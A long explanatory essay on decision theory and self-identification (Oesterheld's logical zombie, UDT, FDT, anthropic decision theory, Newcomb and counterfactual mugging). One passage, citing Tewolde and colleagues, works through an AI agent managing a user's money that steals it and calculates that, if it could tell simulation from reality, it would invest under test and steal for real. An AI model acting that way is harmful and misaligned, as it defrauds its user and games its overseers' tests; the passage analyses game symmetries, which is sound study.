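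### Whether two programs run the same algorithm

One could try to save the original bridge idea by requiring the algorithms to match, not only their outputs. Merge sort and insertion sort, which give the same output, would then count as different. Oesterheld doubted that this could work, because he suspected that statements such as "this physical process implements that algorithm" are never objectively true or false, and he could see no way to test them.

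*When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) gives some support to this doubt. It argues that there is no precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, as opposed to just computing the same function, even for ordinary programs that run one step at a time without randomness or outside input.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. The other repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Starting from 17 and 5, the first version reaches the remainder 2 in a single step, while the second passes through 12 and 7. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one. On a simple machine that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly,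 so any difference between the two versions disappears. Having the machine first convert its numbers to decimal notation could keep the versions distinct, but then it is unclear whether the conversion has changed the algorithm.

In another example, one program finds its answer by following a path down a binary tree, looking up seven values, while a second looks up all 63 values stored at the branching points before it responds. The two have the same states and transitions if a description treats all this as one step, but they differ if it records each lookup. Blass and colleagues conclude that anyone who cares about the lookups should choose a description that shows them, so whether the programs match depends on the chosen level of detail. They also describe chains of small modifications that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, with no clear point at which it stops being the same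 algorithm.

These arguments rely on examples and are not a proof, and they concern programs that somebody has already written down. An agent looking for herself in a grid of cells must also first decide which program, if any, the cells are running. Computing the same function, by contrast, is a precise relation between programs, although no general method can determine for every pair whether it holds. This precision favours the behavioural test over a test of inner workings, at least once we have fixed how to read inputs and outputs.

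A commenter on Oesterheld's September post drew the more radical conclusion that if there is no objective fact about whether an algorithm exists somewhere, there is none about whether agents exist, and so no decision theory can be objectively correct. Oesterheld agreed that the problem seems to imply some relativism about decision theory. He compared decision theories to priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which we can justify only by appealing to further priors, axioms and goals. The commenter replied that a starting point can still be right or wrong, depending on what reality is like, even if nobody can prove which.

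### An extra copy in every world

The behavioural test is also somewhat circular. It compares the output of a process with what the agent does, but if what she does is a physical event, she must first find that event in her model of the world. In his September post, Oesterheld describes an alternative that avoids this circularity. The agent adds to every world model an entity that represents her, either non-physical or causally cut off from everything else, and reasons as if she were certainly that entity. He calls this entity a logical zombie, a term Benja Fallenstein introduced for a different purpose. He uses it as a fiction for making decisions and doesn't claim that such things exist.

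The agent then ranks her acts by

$$V(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{the zombie does } a)\; U(w).$$

The zombie makes her observation in every world, so the observation rules none of them out, and she never has to decide which worlds contain her. Her act still matters because it is evidence about what physical agents do.

In the five-world example, suppose that she initially considers $a$ and $b$ equally likely, and that her act tells her nothing about whether the world is one of the first three. If the zombie does $a$, world 4 gets 2/5, world 5 gets 0, and the other three keep 1/5 each. If it does $b$, world 4 gets 0 and world 5 gets 2/5. The first three worlds hold 3/5 of her credence but add the same amount to the expected value of each act, so she prefers $a$ exactly when world 4 is better than world 5. Ordinary updating gave the same result. As Oesterheld notes, the rule may give a high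 probability to worlds without actual agents, but it doesn't optimise for them because it has hardly any influence there.

He does not apply the rule to Conitzer's bets, but one can reconstruct the calculation from values already found. On Sunday, the plan of buying bet 2 in white rooms only is worth −3/2, and so, by symmetry, is the plan of buying it in black rooms only. Suppose that the zombie sees white, that its choice is certain to match any choice made in a white room, and that it matches a choice made in a black room with probability $p$. If the zombie accepts instead of declining, the probability of a purchase rises from 0 to 1 in white rooms and from $1-p$ to $p$ in black ones. The value of accepting, minus the value of declining, is therefore

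$$-\tfrac32 - \tfrac32(2p-1) = -3p.$$

| Match between the rooms | Evidential double halfing with all-or-nothing identification | Identification by degree | Logical zombie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 99% | +3.88 | −2.98 | −2.97 |
| 75% | +1 | −2.57 | −2.25 |
| 50% | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The loss she expects from accepting shrinks steadily as the match gets weaker, but she still expects a loss whenever $p > 0$. The sudden reversal at 100 per cent is gone, and an agent with a one per cent doubt declines bet 2.

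The last two columns always favor the same act, because identification by degree only divides the same sum, $-3p$, by a positive number, $(1+p)/2$, which is the total weight of the worlds in which the agent has an instance. But with the zombie Beauty needs only the value of $p$, whereas to identify by degree she needed a story in which a single process makes both choices and random processes sometimes replace it.

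### What the fiction costs

Oesterheld was unsure about his own rule. An agent who follows it never updates on her existence, so she may give up a benefit for the sake of a world that very obviously contains nothing like her. He found this often counterintuitive, and he thought that even the ordinary refusal to update is best justified by a prior commitment. He also conceded that the rule is simply wrong as an answer to the original question, because it assigns the agent's algorithm to a fiction rather than to any of the physical things that run it. The rule may also inherit other problems from EDT. For example, if the agent is already certain she won't perform an act, probabilities conditional on that act are undefined.

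Another commenter asked what the zombie adds to updateless decision theory. The commenter said that the original version of that theory already avoided bridges, because it was meant as a form of EDT in which the act is the fact that "this source code implements this policy". The zombie seemed to complicate the theory without solving any further problem. Oesterheld granted that his rule is probably equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of this family. He thought his rule had the advantage of being easy to specify, whereas updateless decision theory, as he understood it, left its counterfactuals to an unspecified module for mathematical intuition. He had also proposed his rule for a different reason, which was to avoid bridges. Others had reached similar theories after abandoning EDT because of cases in which he thought EDT gives the right answer.

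However, he called his rule easy to specify only on the assumption that naturalized induction is solved, which is a large assumption. The zombie has no causal connection to anything, so the agent must get her beliefs about what its choices indicate from somewhere else. In Beauty's case, the story supplies the 1 for white rooms and the $p$ for black ones. An agent with only a grid of cells would have to specify how strongly the behaviour of every pattern in it depends on hers, which again requires her to recognise agents in physics. But a small mistake about the strength of a correlation now changes her values only slightly, whereas a mistaken bridge could make her rule out a world altogether.

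### Causal agents, and choosing a function

A causal agent can't use the zombie. It has no physical effects, so CDT assigns the same value to every act it might perform.

More generally, an evidential agent needs a bridge to determine which worlds her observation rules out, but within a world she can take another agent's choice into account whether or not she considers that agent to be herself. A causal agent can do so only if she thinks she might be that agent. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent's decision to leave the visible thousand behind therefore depends entirely on whether her bridge allows that she might be the prediction, while an evidential agent leaves it behind either way.

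Oesterheld mentions that a causalist could avoid this problem by redefining causation so that the zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical instances. As he understood it in 2017, most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in AI safety, preferred a theory of this kind. *Functional Decision Theory*, by two researchers there, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), describes such a theory in detail. Their agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. The function plays much the same role as the zombie, since it has no particular location and several physical systems can compute it.

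They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if one gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too. Different algorithms, such as merge sort and insertion sort, are therefore no obstacle to this theory if they compute the same function. The theory also doesn't require the calculators to be perfectly reliable. The chance that a cosmic ray hits one of them weakens the dependence between them but doesn't eliminate it.

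The theory is also stricter than Oesterheld's test in another way. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should smoke, because the lesion is only correlated with her decision and doesn't compute it. Suppose the correlation were perfect, so that exactly the people who choose to smoke have the lesion. If the lesion's presence is read as the output "smoke", the lesion passes the behavioural test, and an agent who follows Oesterheld's sentence literally would have to count it as herself. Requiring a shared function excludes the lesion, as well as unrelated processes that happen to agree. But this requires a fact about which function a physical process computes, which is close to the kind of fact that Oesterheld doubted.

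Even if there are such facts, it isn't obvious how the theory applies to rooms of different colours. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent can't imagine her function giving two different outputs for the same input. If the colour of the walls isn't part of the input, one output settles what Beauty does in both white and black rooms. If it is part of the input, the function's output for white rooms doesn't by itself fix its output for black ones, just as a calculator's answer to one sum doesn't fix its answer to another.

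## When symmetric copies need to act differently

Identification lets Beauty change her choices in the white and black rooms together, which is enough when the best plan is to act the same way in both. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, described a case in which the best plan requires different acts in symmetric situations. In that case, an agent who assumes that every copy does what she does misses out on at least half of the money.

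### Two numbered copies

A being called Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy learns her own number and then chooses A or B without contact with the other. Each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

Swapping the numbers throughout this description leaves it unchanged, so the two situations are isomorphic. A copy who is certain that her number can't affect her choice therefore counts the other copy as herself. If the other copy chooses as she does, A and B each pay nothing. She can do better by randomising, provided the other copy's randomness is independent of hers. If each chooses A with probability $x$, they choose differently with probability $2x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/2, so she can expect at most 5 dollars, whereas the plan "1 takes A, 2 takes B" pays 10 dollars for certain.

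Dai raised this case as an objection to the original version of his own theory, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* labels UDT 1.0. An agent who follows this version ignores her observation when weighing possible worlds, so she would not make Beauty's mistake of dropping world BG. But she still evaluates one act at a time. Copy 1 must work out what her choosing A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both acts are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then her choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both acts are then worth 10, and she may as well take A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

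An agent could still succeed if she started with the right beliefs. When she saw the number 1, she would believe that A wins and B loses, and when she saw 2, the reverse. One of Dai's readers constructed such an agent, and another objected that this writes the answer into her beliefs.

The problem gets worse with more copies. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, considers $N$ agents who can't tell themselves apart and need to spread out. If they choose at random, each collides with another with probability $1-(1-1/N)^{N-1}$, which is 50 per cent for two agents and approaches 63 per cent as the team grows. Giving each agent a fixed identity number solves the problem if the best assignment never changes, but not if it depends on something that no single agent can observe.

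### Choosing the whole map

In Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, the agent compares complete maps from numbers to acts without using her own number. She chooses the map with the highest ex ante value and only then looks up the act it prescribes for her number.

| Number 1 does | Number 2 does | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |

Two maps tie for best, so the copies must break the tie in the same way. They do, because they run the same program, which might take whichever of the two maps comes first on its list. Copies with different programs might break the tie differently. If Omega had labelled them with a spade and a club, each program might put its own copy's symbol first and assign it A, and both copies would choose A.

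The same repair works for identification. Suppose the agent counts both copies as herself but chooses a map from the observations in the class $K$ to acts, rather than one act for all of them. The derivation for $K$ still works, because the instances in a history share its utility whatever each of them does. She then finds the best plan, but her choice no longer depends on her beliefs about which copy she is.

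When the best map prescribes the same act for every observation, identification works without the repair. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars. She gets nothing if a simulation of her that saw the other side chooses differently. Under UDT 1.0 she may take the 10, depending on what she expects the simulation to do. She takes the 20 if she chooses a whole map, or if she just identifies with the simulation.

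*Kant-Q* (2026) draws a similar distinction in work on learning algorithms. Its algorithm looks for the act that every agent would want all agents to take. But if each agent sees the situation from her own perspective, a shared policy such as tit-for-tat can prescribe different acts to different agents. One then has to ask which policy they would all want everyone to follow, which the algorithm's table of acts can't represent.

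A number can help even if it says nothing about a copy's position. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, imagine an AI agent that manages a user's money. It gets 1 for investing the money and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs it once in a simulation that it can't tell from reality, and if it steals there, it gets nothing. An agent that steals with probability $p$ expects

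$$(1-p)^2 + 3p(1-p) = 1 + p - 2p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 1/4$, where it equals 9/8. Two distinct players who don't know which of them is in the simulation could do better by having one always invest and the other always steal. Half the time the thief is the one with the real money, so this plan is worth 3/2. Numbering the two runs of a single agent would have the same effect. If the number also revealed which run was real, the agent could invest in the simulation and steal in reality, for 3.

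### Why the ranking has to come from before the observation

One might hope to keep ordinary updating and simply apply it to whole maps. But as Oesterheld pointed out, an agent's favourite policy can change with her observation. Conitzer's bet 2 provides an example if we value all four policies from each point of view:

| Policy | On Sunday | In a white room | In a black room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
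| Accept in both | −3 | +4 | +4 |
| Accept in white only | −3/2 | −2 | +6 |
| Accept in black only | −3/2 | +6 | −2 |
| Decline in both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the white room, Beauty has ruled out BG, so she wants to decline there and accept in black rooms. In the black room, she wants to decline there and accept in the white room. If she follows her current favourite each time, she declines in both rooms. This happens to be the best plan, though she didn't rank it first in either room. Only the Sunday column gives her a single ranking to follow throughout.

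Updating doesn't always work out this well for the agent. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for, say, 100, and on heads it pays her 10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950. But an agent who has updated on tails expects only to lose 100 by paying, so she refuses unless she thinks she might be inside the predictor's simulation.

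An agent who chooses whole policies doesn't need a list of isomorphic situations or a theory of which objects are herself. The approach assumes that she follows the same policy whenever she chooses, and that she can calculate what would happen if she did. She must also be willing to lose money in the world she can see for the sake of worlds she knows are not actual.

She also has many more options to compare. With two acts and 20 observations, there are 1,048,576 maps from observations to acts, even without randomising. Tewolde and colleagues note that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty, since it is NP-complete to distinguish problems in which some policy reaches a given target from those in which every policy falls short by a fixed margin. The agent also doesn't know in advance what her own program will output, so she needs probabilities for mathematical facts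 she hasn't yet worked out, and there is no settled theory of how to assign them.

### Which act corresponds to which

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which two exact copies each choose heads or tails. In the matching game, each gets 1 if they choose alike, and in the differing game, each gets 1 if they choose differently. Copies always win the matching game, since any reason, however arbitrary, that leads one to choose heads also leads the other to choose heads. In the differing game they can win at most half the time, by each tossing a coin. If their surroundings are also identical, so that their coins land the same way, they never win.

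Yet swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player only turns each game into the other, so standard game theory, which ignores names, treats the two as the same game. The post concludes that the reasoning is correct in both games. An agent who reasons from the fact that her copy will choose as she does must therefore treat options differently depending on their names.

A commenter replied that computer scientists already regard these as two problems, agreement and symmetry-breaking. If the copies could communicate, each could toss a coin $n$ times and send the results, and they would then choose differently with probability at least $1 - 1/2^n$. The post's author answered that perfect copies would send each other identical messages. This is right if their coin tosses also match, but the commenter's method assumes independent tosses.

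Another commenter suggested letting the players see their numbers. The author answered that copies who see different numbers are no longer guaranteed to choose alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. But they can still cooperate if they choose a map from numbers to actions by its value before anyone has a number. In the dilemma against an exact copy, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a map on which one defects and the other cooperates gives them 3 and 0, an average of 1.5.

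The penny games show that "perfectly correlated" is incomplete as it stands. The behavioural test takes for granted that we know which act of a process $X$ counts as the same act as the agent's. A complete test needs a matching $\mu$, which pairs each of her acts with an act of $X$:

$$P(X \text{ does } \mu(a) \mid \text{she does } a) = 1.$$

For bet 2, the payoffs determine the matching. Declining always pays nothing, so accepting in a white room can only correspond to accepting in a black one. In Dai's case, two matchings preserve the payoffs when we swap the copies. One pairs A with A and B with B, and the other pairs A with B and B with A. These are the two implications that copy 1 tried, so she couldn't have used the symmetry of the problem to determine which one holds.

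*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) proves that if several isomorphisms match the same two games, they all send any given outcome to outcomes with the same payoffs. The choice of isomorphism therefore doesn't affect payoffs when we translate a complete outcome from one game into the other. This doesn't settle Dai's problem, because the copies need to know which outcomes can occur, and that depends on the matching. If copy 1 takes A, one matching leads to A and A, worth nothing, and the other leads to A and B, worth 10 each.

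*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports the same ambiguity in an experiment. The researchers had an algorithm learn a relabelling of acts in a small coordination game that would preserve the expected return of good policies. Leaving the acts alone and swapping them both did so, and the learning objective scored them equally, so the researchers had to add a small bias towards the swap to get it.

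Much work on isomorphic games assumes that the problem doesn't arise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) assumes that players play isomorphic games isomorphically, provided no act is strictly worse than another whatever the other player does. The assumption is plausible in many settings, but exact copies violate it in the penny games. Both players choosing heads in the matching game corresponds to one choosing heads and the other tails in the differing game, which exact copies can't reliably do.

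An agent who doesn't know which matching holds can still take her uncertainty into account when she chooses. Tewolde and colleagues describe two players who don't know each other and are paid only if they choose the same colour. Matching on yellow, blue or green pays 12, and matching on red pays 10. The three better colours differ only in name, so players who can't rely on names should give each the same probability. If they randomise evenly among the three, they match a third of the time and expect 4, so they do better by both choosing red and getting 10 for certain. Exact copies who know that they use the same names can both pick yellow and get 12.

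Sometimes no mutual matching exists. In the competitive game Matching Pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Say one player's options are up and down, and the other's are left and right. The players' positions are symmetric, but only if up corresponds to left, left to down, down to right, and right to up. Following this correspondence from up to the other player's option and back leads to down instead of up. The players can respect this symmetry only if each chooses between their two options at random with equal probability.

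### Something that always does the opposite

Suppose Beauty wakes only in white rooms. In black rooms, a machine deals with the bookie on her behalf and always does the opposite of what she would do in a white room. Does the machine count as her?

Taken literally, the behavioural test excludes the machine, because it declines when she accepts. But the machine passes if it prints a tick whenever it declines and our code reads a tick as "accept". So whether an object copies her or contradicts her depends partly on our notation, but her influence on her winnings does not depend on it.

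Excluding the machine would also bring back the bias that Conitzer found. Suppose the bookie lowers his price in white rooms from 24 to 23. If she accepts there, the machine declines in black rooms, and the average over the four worlds is

$$\tfrac14(-23 + 10 + 10 + 0) = -\tfrac34.$$

If she declines, the machine accepts, and the average is $\tfrac14(0 + 9 + 9 - 24) = -\tfrac32$. Accepting is the better plan. But if an evidential Beauty sees the white walls and drops BG, she values accepting at −1 and declining at +6, so she declines. If she instead counts the machine as an instance whose acts are the reverse of hers, BG stays in the calculation and she accepts.

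So for making decisions, an object that always does the opposite can be an instance, provided the agent records the matching. This somewhat stretches the usual meaning of "identify", since few people would regard a machine built to contradict them as themselves. It is unclear from Oesterheld's sentence whether he meant to include such objects.

### Linked decisions instead of shared identity

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent who asks how her decision constrains the decisions of others, rather than which objects are her. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will choose alike". It is self-confirming if believing it would lead both agents to make it true. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises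 expected utility given those linkings, using the probabilities that an outsider would assign to the worlds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, they both defect, and the belief is false. In Dai's case, believing that they will choose differently makes A and B look equally good to the copies, so they may both take A. If both copies adopt the linking "1 takes A and 2 takes B", they make it true and receive 10. The same holds for "1 takes B and 2 takes A", but the copies need to adopt the same linking.

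| Case | Identification with one act for all instances | Whole-policy choice | Anthropic decision theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 2 | declines | declines | declines |
| 10 or 20 dollars | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Numbered copies | 5 on average | 10 | 10, given a shared linking |
| Differing pennies, no numbers | 1/2 on average | 1/2 on average | 1/2 on average |

The entries for anthropic decision theory are reconstructions, since Armstrong doesn't discuss these cases. The averages assume that the copies can randomise independently.

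His theory doesn't require the agents to be identical. In his example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She cares only about the total going to some cause, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. Suppose each awakened agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more, perhaps because she likes its colour. The agents can still link their decisions at prices below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it, because both kinds of agent want the same thing there. They can't link them at prices in between, because if they assumed that they would choose alike, those who liked the colour would buy and the others wouldn't, contradicting the assumption.

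The theory gives no answer to how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads. Armstrong considers this an advantage, because halfers and thirders can make the same decisions while assigning different probabilities. He defends the theory for non-identical agents on practical grounds, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. The theory also assumes that these agents can commit themselves and have agreed how to divide the gains, because each may favour a different linking. He leaves open how they should divide the gains. He also leaves open how to handle linkings that are likely but not certain, so the theory as stated gives no recommendation for a Beauty with a one per cent doubt about whether her decisions are linked.

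### Finding the symmetries

An agent who reasons from isomorphic situations must first find them. Tewolde and colleagues studied how hard this is for games written as a table of every player's acts and payoffs. They define a symmetry as a one-to-one relabelling of acts that keeps each player's acts together and preserves all payoffs. The relabelling can swap players, acts or both.

Another player is in a position like yours if some symmetry of the game maps one of you to the other. Even in two-player zero-sum games, deciding whether such a symmetry exists is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same pattern of connections. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism, though many researchers suspect that it is easier than NP-hard problems.

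The difficulty comes from matching the acts. A computer can find the symmetries in polynomial time if the acts keep their labels and only the players change places, or if the number of acts per player stays below a fixed bound. Beauty has only two acts, accepting and declining, so the symmetries of her problem would be easy to find, at least if it were given as such a table.

Respecting the symmetries can make a problem harder to solve. When all players share the same payoff, one can find the best combination of acts by looking for the highest payoff in the table. If symmetric players must use the same probabilities, finding the best strategy becomes a continuous optimisation problem, and the paper shows that gradient descent is in general about the best available method for solving it.

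Beauty's problem also includes observations and a sequence of events, which these tables don't show. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) surveys definitions of symmetry for such problems. Under one definition, a symmetry is a way of relabeling agents, states, acts and observations together that preserves the rewards and the probabilities of what happens and what each agent sees. This is close to what "isomorphic" means for the white and black rooms. Tewolde and colleagues leave two extensions of their results to future work, one to games played in sequence and the other to approximate symmetries, such as two rooms in which the bookie's prices differ by a penny.

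## What the proposal implies for agents in a larger world

Dai's two copies know that they both exist, but an agent who is unsure which universe she lives in usually doesn't know how many others in it, if any, choose as she does. Counting them as herself can change both what an act seems to be worth and which universes she treats as possible.

### Two buttons

Oesterheld's September post describes two problems that separate these effects. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the first button adds 1 to the value of the world, and pressing the second subtracts 50. The agent knows that the chooser in the first room is an instance of her. In One Button Per World, the rooms are in different possible worlds, only one of which exists, and the agent knows that the chooser in world 1 is an instance of her.

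Suppose that the two choices are certain to match, and that the worlds in the second problem are equally likely. Pressing is then worth the following, compared with not pressing:

| Problem and theory | The second chooser is not an instance | The second chooser is an instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Button Per Agent, EDT | −49 | −49 |
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | +1 | −24.5 |
| One Button Per World, EDT | +1 | −24.5 |
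| One Button Per World, CDT | +1 | −24.5 |

In the first problem, an evidential agent expects both buttons to be pressed if she presses hers, so she values pressing at $1 - 50 = -49$, whoever the other chooser is. A causal agent cares about the second button only if she might be the one pressing it. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either chooser, she values pressing at $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 50 = -24.5$.

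In the second problem, identification matters to both theories. If the chooser in world 2 is not an instance of the agent, the agent concludes that world 2 doesn't exist, and pressing is safe. If it is, world 2 keeps its probability of 1/2 and pressing is again worth −24.5. Each world contains one instance, so halfers and thirders agree. The agent should press only if world 1 is more than 50 times as likely as world 2.

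Presumably the choices match because neither chooser can tell which button she has. The match can't come from a symmetry between the payoffs, as it did in the white and black rooms, because these payoffs differ. If the choosers could tell which button they had, they could follow the plan of pressing only in world 1, which is worth 1/2 in advance.

### Predictors that run a simulation

One Button Per Agent is essentially Newcomb's problem. Pressing the button corresponds to taking both boxes, which gains a thousand if the agent is real and costs a million if she is the predictor's simulation. Suppose she cares only about the real agent's money. If her credence that she is the simulation is $q$, CDT values taking only the closed box, compared with taking both, at

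$$1{,}000{,}000\,q - 1{,}000\,(1-q).$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above 1/1001, so a causal agent needs only a slight suspicion that she is simulated.

With the predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time, a thirder has credence 1/3 that she is in the simulation, and the formula gives about 332,667. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth 750,000 and taking both is worth 251,000. The difference is 499,000, and dividing it by 1.5, the expected number of times she chooses, gives the thirder's figure.

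Joe Carlsmith, who devised the red-jacket case, doesn't think that simulations can rescue CDT. The rescue would work only if the simulated agent can't tell that she is simulated and cares about the real agent. If "you are the simulation" were written on her wall, she could take one box, and the real agent could then take both and prove the prediction wrong. If the predictor deletes her as soon as she has chosen, and she cares only about herself, the money is of no use to her. So a selfish causal agent who is unsure which of the two she is takes both boxes.

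Carlsmith adds that under causal decision theory, a selfish agent in a prisoner's dilemma with her copy defects whichever of the two she is. A predictor might also rely on her genes, or on having watched many people like her, and then there is no simulation that she might be. Identifying with everything perfectly correlated with her would still cover such a prediction if it is certain to match her choice. It doesn't help with selfish agents, an issue that doesn't arise in Oesterheld's button problems because both choosers have the same utility function.

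### When causal reasoning reproduces the best plan

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* works out how far a causal agent can justify that policy by adjusting her beliefs about who she might be. Its model contains "dependants", parts of the world whose policies depend on hers. The paper's most general rule extends thirding by weighting each expected instance of a dependant according to how strongly the dependant's policy responds to a small change in hers.

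Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever the dependence is differentiable (roughly, has no breaks or kinks). CDT then gives the agent no reason to leave a policy exactly when shifting a little probability towards any act would bring no first-order gain in ex ante utility. The ex ante optimal policy meets this condition. It is optimal in an evidential sense, because the paper evaluates a policy by conditioning on the agent's following it. If a predictor had read a causal agent's genes at birth, the agent would still plan to take both boxes, no matter when in its life it made the plan.

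As in Taylor's theorem, bad policies can also satisfy CDT. Dorothea, whose twin Theodora chooses twice without remembering the first time, has three policies that CDT gives her no reason to leave. Always betraying her twin is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19, the most she can get, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, her worst policy.

The result fails if the dependence can be discontinuous. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine whenever the predicted probability that the agent will drink it is above zero. Good wine is worth 1, abstaining 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects to follow this policy infers that the wine is safe. If she is the person holding the bottle, drinking gains her 1. If she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the person with the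 bottle won't drink. Under CDT, she should therefore drink.

No theory of self-locating belief can prevent this if it gives some credence to being an exact copy that is sure to exist and no credence to situations that can't arise under the agent's policy. An evidential agent doesn't drink the wine, because drinking it would be conclusive evidence of poison.

The result also requires that the copies randomise independently. In an example adapted from Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on extracting money from causal agents, the agent may pay 1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated her and put 3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If her coin tosses always match the simulation's, any box she takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, the 3 is equally likely to be in each box. If she is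 the real agent, taking a box is then worth $\tfrac32 - 1 = \tfrac12$, so she takes one.

Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow an agent to think she might be someone with different observations, as in a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes differ in colour. If her policy is also linked to choosers she doesn't think she might be, CDT can miss the best plan, and they cite Conitzer's paper for the corresponding problem in EDT. An evidential agent has much the same reason to identify with the chooser in the black room. Their theorem extends to several observations, but it covers changes to the policy at only one observation at a time, so an agent can still get stuck like the forgetful player who goes left twice.

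### Worlds of different sizes

The number of instances matters more when it varies between worlds. Suppose a small world has one instance of the agent, and acting there loses 100. An equally likely large world has 1,000 instances, and each act there gains 1. All the instances see the same thing and choose alike, and the agent cares about the total.

| Pairing | Value of acting | She acts if the small-world cost is below |
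| --- | --- | --- |
| EDT with double halfing | +450 | 1,000 |
| CDT with thirding | about +0.9 | 1,000 |
| EDT with thirding | about +999 | 1,000,000 |
| CDT with double halfing | −49.5 | 1 |

The evidential double halfer keeps both worlds at 1/2 and counts every act, which gives $\tfrac12(-100) + \tfrac12(1{,}000) = 450$. The causal thirder gives the large world a credence of 1,000/1,001 but counts only her own act:

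$$\frac{1\cdot(-100) + 1{,}000\cdot 1}{1{,}001} = \frac{900}{1{,}001} \approx 0.9.$$

As in Sleeping Beauty, the two values have the same sign because the second is the first divided by the expected number of instances, which is 500.5 here.

In a large world, however, the instances would rarely all see the same thing. Suppose each of the 1,000 choosers in the large world has a room of a different colour, and the single chooser in the small world has one of those colours at random. If the agent's room is blue, she has seen something that is certain to exist in the large world but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing in the small one. An ordinary double halfer therefore raises her credence in the large world from 1/2 to 1,000/1,001. If she still expects all the choosers to act alike, under EDT she also multiplies the gain by 1,000, and she values acting at about 999, as an evidential thirder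 does.

If acting costs 5,000 in the small world, the plan of always acting is worth $\tfrac12(-5{,}000 + 1{,}000) = -2{,}000$, but she still acts because her limit is now 1,000,000. This is Conitzer's bias with a thousand colours instead of two. If she identifies with the choosers in rooms of every colour, the probability of each world returns to 1/2, her limit falls to 1,000, and she declines.

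A rule that keeps open every world containing an instance of the agent might seem to stop her from learning anything. Suppose 1,000 copies of her each use a calculator to check a mathematical statement that they consider 50 per cent likely. Each calculator independently gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. The agent's calculator shows "true". Even if the statement were false, some copy would almost certainly see "true", so a double halfer's credence in the statement stays at about 1/2.

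She can still bet sensibly. If the statement is true, about 990 copies see "true" and win the bet, and if it is false, about 10 see "true" and lose. So she accepts odds of up to 99 to 1, as someone with a single calculator would. An evidential thirder multiplies a credence of 99 to 1 by the same ratio of winners to losers, so she accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1.

### Paying for a world that did not happen

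Identification can also require an agent to give up money in the only world she believes exists. In counterfactual mugging, a coin has landed tails and a predictor, Omega, asks her for $100. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out several other reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the toss, so she can't have committed herself to it specifically. She won't meet Omega again, so she can't earn the money back later. The coin is deterministic, so almost no branch of a quantum multiverse contains a version of her who saw heads.

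According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, while updateless decision theory pays. An EDT agent who identifies with everything perfectly correlated with her also pays, even though Omega has truthfully told her that the coin landed tails. In the heads world, Omega's prediction is certain to match her choice, so it counts as an instance of her even if Omega simulated nobody. Each world then contains an instance, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2 and paying is worth 4,950, as it was before the toss.

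One defence of paying uses a symmetrical version of the case, but this version doesn't show that an agent should care about a world that isn't actual. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for 100 and then pays 10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who cares about her counterfactual self gains 9,900 for certain, while one who doesn't care gets nothing. But if an agent knows that she would decide alike either way, she has an ordinary evidential reason to pay, because paying shows that she will receive 10,000.

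People's intuitions also depend on how the problem is described. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. But in that version, paying can bring more money in later rounds, so even an agent that follows causal decision theory may pay.

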